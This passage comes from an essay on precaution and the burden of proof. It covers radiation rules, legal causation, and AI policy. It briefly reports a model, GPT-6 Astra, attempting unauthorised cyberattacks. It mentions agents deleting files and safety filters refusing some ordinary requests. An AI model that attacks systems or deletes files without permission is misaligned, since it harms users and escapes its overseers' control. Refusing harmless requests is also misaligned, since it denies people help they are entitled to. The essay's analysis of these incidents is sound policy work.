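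The limits alone would protect workers poorly. Under the linear model, a worker who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would have an extra 10% risk of dying of cancer. Two years at the limit add up to 100 mSv, and INWORKS found more cancer deaths with rising dose below that total, although the agency described the limits in its press release as well below the levels associated with known health effects. Workers have stayed far under the limit while ALARA applied. Kathryn Higley, who heads the country's radiation protection council, told the Associated Press that if ALARA is dropped, the United States may need to adopt the international recommendation of 20 mSv a year on average.

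Higley also gave an example of a precaution that could do more damage than the radiation it guards against. A worker who wears full protective gear and a respirator to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress.

The projected savings are small, at $9.53 million a year for the industry and about $950,000 for regulators, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). At $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year would cancel them out. That is 0.2 mSv each for 100,000 workers, or one expected death a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist whom Nuclear News interviewed, thought workers might demand higher pay, which would also wipe out the savings. The commission hopes for a larger benefit, that simpler rules will help companies build reactors. If those reactors replaced coal plants, they would prevent deaths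 from air pollution, which are also untraceable. But a saving of $10 million a year is weak evidence that ALARA is what holds reactors back.

The proposal would also let plants emit more radioactivity before they must justify it. The threshold, measured as the yearly dose to a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site, would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv. The commission estimates that this would raise the person's risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04% to 0.09%. The increase is the same as the invented pill's, but over a lifetime instead of a year. If 1,000 people lived at the fence and received the full dose, one extra death would occur about every 140 years. Few people live that close, so the total harm is probably very small, although no study of the neighbours could confirm it.

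At a public meeting, someone asked why the commission had not considered harms other than cancer. An official replied that there was no peer-reviewed consensus model to use in the time available, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. That is a fair description of the science, but leaving these harms out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming they are zero.

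The rule is not yet final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated in September, lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. Public comments closed on 31 August, and some commenters asked for a compromise. ASTRO (2026), the American society of radiation oncologists, supported the graded approach but wanted hospitals to keep strong programmes based on ALARA.

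### Victims who cannot prove their case

A regulator can act on a risk to a whole population, but a court usually has to decide about one person. In an American or English civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant's product *more likely than not* caused the injury. If the only evidence is statistical, lawyers often turn to the relative risk, which is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people:

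share of exposed cases caused by the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk.

Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 150, a relative risk of 1.5. It has caused 50 of the 150 cancers, so each patient can show only a one-in-three chance that the chemical caused theirs. If a court requires a chance above one half, all 150 patients lose. The chance exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2.

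| Exposure | Relative risk | Share of cases it caused |
|---|---|---|
| The invented pill | 1.05 | 5% |
| Steroids after a head injury | 1.18 | 15% |
| Rofecoxib, standard dose | 1.47 | 32% |
| Rofecoxib, high dose | 3.6 | 72% |
| 10 to 20 cigarettes a day | 10 | 90% |

By the INWORKS estimate, a nuclear worker would reach a relative risk of 2 at a dose of about 1.9 grays, nearly a hundred times the average dose.

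In 1995, an American appeals court required families suing over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, to show that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and they could not. Not every court applies this rule. New Jersey's supreme court had held in 1992 that a relative risk of 2 is one piece of evidence among others. A claimant with an unusually high dose, or with none of the other common causes of the disease, may have a better case than the average relative risk suggests.

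The rule gives companies odd incentives. The company in the example pays nothing for the 50 cancers it caused. If it had caused 110, there would be 210 patients, each with a 52% chance of being a victim, and it might have to compensate all of them, almost twice as many as it harmed. A company whose product does a little harm to many people is therefore safe from such lawsuits until it crosses the threshold, when it overpays. The same problem would affect Wentworth's proposal to make AI companies pay for the damage they do. It would be much easier to hold a company liable for a chatbot that gave one person lethal advice than for one that made millions of people slightly lonelier.

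In papers including *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000), the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins argue that the calculation itself is flawed because it counts only the *excess* cases, those that would not have occurred by a given time without the exposure. An exposure can also make a disease appear earlier than it otherwise would have. Suppose the chemical caused 40 of the 100 cancers that the town would have had anyway to appear ten years early. It would then have contributed to 90 of the 150 cases, or 60%, and each patient would pass the test, even though the relative risk would still be 1.5.

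Researchers cannot tell from population data alone how many cases an exposure has hastened, so courts can't correct the calculation without assumptions about how the disease develops. If the exposure never protects anyone, the usual formula gives a minimum for the probability that it contributed, so a low figure does not show that it probably didn't. Defendants can rightly reply that hastening a cancer by a week is not the same as causing it, but that is an argument about how much they should pay. Robins and Greenland have suggested basing compensation on years of life lost, since the average loss is easier to estimate.

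Some compensation schemes can pay workers even when the estimated probability that their job caused their cancer is below 50%. A British scheme for radiation workers makes partial payments once that probability reaches 20%, and at one third a worker receives half the full amount. The American programme for nuclear weapons workers keeps the 50% threshold but applies it to the upper end of a 99% uncertainty range, so doubt favours the worker. Both schemes pay some people whose jobs did not cause their cancers, but that seems a lesser fault than paying none of the victims.

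### How much evidence should AI rules require?

AI policy has a similar argument about the burden of proof. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against disasters, such as attacks causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

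In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue more broadly that scientific understanding, rather than hype, should guide AI rules. They also want the rules to produce more evidence by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

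In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept the value of evidence but warn against demanding too much of it before acting. A high standard of evidence favours action on risks that are easy to measure and have happened before over action on risks that are diffuse, slow or new. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies the rules would govern, which can choose what to study and disclose. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation.

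The previous cases confirm the point about measurement. A legislator who required proof of harm could find many documented reports of agents deleting files, but only one trial of what giving up AI assistants does to loneliness. The history is less decisive, because a company can demand more research out of self-interest and still be right. Tobacco and oil companies were wrong, but companies have also asked for evidence about things that turned out to be harmless, and nobody has a fair count of hidden harms and false alarms.

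The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies produce evidence. They differ mainly on what governments should do until that evidence exists. If a government permits everything until someone proves harm, companies do best by not looking for it. Requiring companies to prove safety first would rule out every large language model, because no test can show that any harm is exactly zero.

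### Risks that nobody can estimate

Precaution seems easiest to justify for the worst dangers, because even a small probability of catastrophe can justify a very burdensome rule. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events, from a tested theory or from personal judgement. Human extinction through AI has no similar events or tested theory, so only judgement is left. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. Nobody can check which group is better at forecasting this risk, since ruling out even a 1% risk would take about 300 comparable occasions without a disaster.

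The estimate of 500 radiation deaths is also an extrapolation, but it is based on cancers that researchers have counted at higher doses and a mechanism they partly understand. The estimate of a 3% chance of extinction has no such basis. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use extinction estimates to justify burdensome restrictions on people who reasonably disagree. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

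This is a good reason to distrust the probability estimates, but it applies equally to low ones. A government that ignores the risk is acting as if the probability were close to zero, and it has no record or theory to support that either. The argument is also weaker for dangers short of extinction, because testers can measure whether a model breaks into a simulated company network and compare the results with records of real break-ins.

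In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer scientist Wei Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and officials can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders will probably delay a release until legible problems are solved, but they will not delay it for problems they cannot see. Solving legible problems may therefore do harm by bringing the release forward. Suppose a company is waiting to release a system until a legible problem is fixed, which should take two years, while an illegible problem would take five. If researchers fix the legible problem in one year, the release comes a year earlier, so there is one year less to work on the illegible problem before then. Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible may be more valuable than solving legible ones.

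The argument assumes that leaders wait to release a model until its known faults are fixed, but they do not always do so. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI found that the model attempted unauthorised cyberattacks more often than its predecessors, and OpenAI released it anyway. If companies release models with known faults, fixing those faults prevents harm and may not hasten release. Someone could also call any number of problems illegible. Dai's advice to make problems legible partly answers this, because it means explaining them well enough for others to check, and checking will show that some supposed problems are not real.

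### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

AI companies have already taken precautions without evidence of harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because, for the first time, its tests could not clearly rule it out. OpenAI did much the same for biological weapons when it released ChatGPT agent two months later.

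These decisions reversed the burden of proof. With earlier models, a poor score on a weapons test was good evidence of safety, because a model that can't answer the questions can't help much. Once models answered most of the questions, the tests could no longer show whether a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon or only reproduce textbook knowledge. A company that waited for proof of danger would have needed to see somebody try to make a weapon with the model's help.

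The precaution was narrow, which limited the burden it imposed. It consisted mainly of tighter security and filters that block dangerous conversations about weapons. Anthropic's researchers had reported that an early version of the filters refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by about 24%. If all the additional refused requests were harmless, that is 3,800 unnecessary refusals per million requests. This is a nuisance for biology students, but much less disruptive than withholding the model.

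Precaution is harder to sustain when it is expensive. Anthropic's policy had also committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it revised the policy, dropping the commitment to pause on its own but promising regular public reports on risk. It acknowledged that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that ambiguous results made a weak case for persuading others to act. A company that pauses alone bears the full burden, and the public may get little of the benefit if its rivals continue. In 2025 the same uncertainty had been enough to justify inexpensive filters, but it was not enough for Anthropic to keep a promise that could have endangered its place in the industry.

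### What each mistake costs

A simple rule for such decisions is to take a precaution if

probability of harm × size of harm × share of it that the precaution prevents > cost of the precaution.

If a filter costs $10 million and would prevent 80% of a $1 billion harm, it is worth having when the probability of harm is above 1.25%. A regulator who waited until harm was more likely than not would make an expensive mistake. If the filter cost $500 million, the probability would have to be above 62.5%. No single standard of proof suits both cases, so it is misleading to treat "precaution" and "evidence" as opposing policies.

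The rule goes wrong when people enter a vast harm and a made-up probability, since this can justify any precaution. It also goes wrong when they forget that precautions can harm people. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, roughly 150,000 people left their homes. Japan's government has recorded more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture from indirect effects of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and the strain of moving. On the linear model, preventing that many cancer deaths would have meant sparing each evacuee about 300 mSv of radiation, but UNSCEAR estimated that evacuation spared adults up to about 50 mSv.

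The comparison is unfair to the officials in one respect, because in the first days they did not know how much radiation would escape. The earthquake and tsunami, not fear of radiation, also caused some of those deaths. But people who invoke precaution often count only the harm from the thing they fear. Many of the dead were old and frail, and moving them quickly out of hospitals and care homes was probably far more dangerous than waiting.

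### Rules that make someone look

A government has options besides acting now and ignoring the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a product does $1 billion of harm a year, and that a rule costing $100 million a year would prevent all of it. Over ten years, the options compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | $1 billion |
| Never impose it | $500 million |
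| Spend $5 million on a reliable one-year study, then decide | $100 million |
| Spend $5 million on a study with 20% power, then decide | $467 million |

The reliable study is by far the best choice, even though the product is probably harmless. The weak study is hardly better than doing nothing, because officials treat a study that detects no harm as permission. It also has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless product as harmful. A rule that requires evidence must therefore specify how large a harm the study has to be able to detect.

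American drug regulators wrote such a rule in 2008, after the diabetes drug rosiglitazone was suspected of causing heart attacks. Before approval, the maker of a new diabetes drug had to show that the upper bound on the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was below 1.8. If the bound was above 1.3, the company usually had to continue studying the drug after it went on sale. The rule let patients use new drugs while the evidence grew, and it made companies responsible for following up inconclusive results.

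The trials were large and expensive, and most found no increase in these events. But a trial of saxagliptin with about 16,500 patients found that 3.5% of those on the drug went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. Another company ran a trial of empagliflozin to rule out harm and found that the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38%.

California took a modest step in this direction for AI in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike the bill he had vetoed, it mostly requires companies to disclose information. But the incident reports cover dramatic events, such as a death after developers lose control of a model. They would not show that a chatbot had made its users slightly lonelier, because that would not count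 as an incident.

A law would have to require comparisons to reveal small effects. It could require a company with more than 100 million users to delay some new features for a random group, and to publish the smallest effect on users' lives that the comparison could have detected. The requirement could grow with the number of users, as the total harm does, and exempt small companies. No feasible study can determine the effect of something like 10 mSv of radiation. In such cases, a regulator can only extrapolate from what researchers have measured, set a price on the estimated harm, and revise it when the estimate changes.
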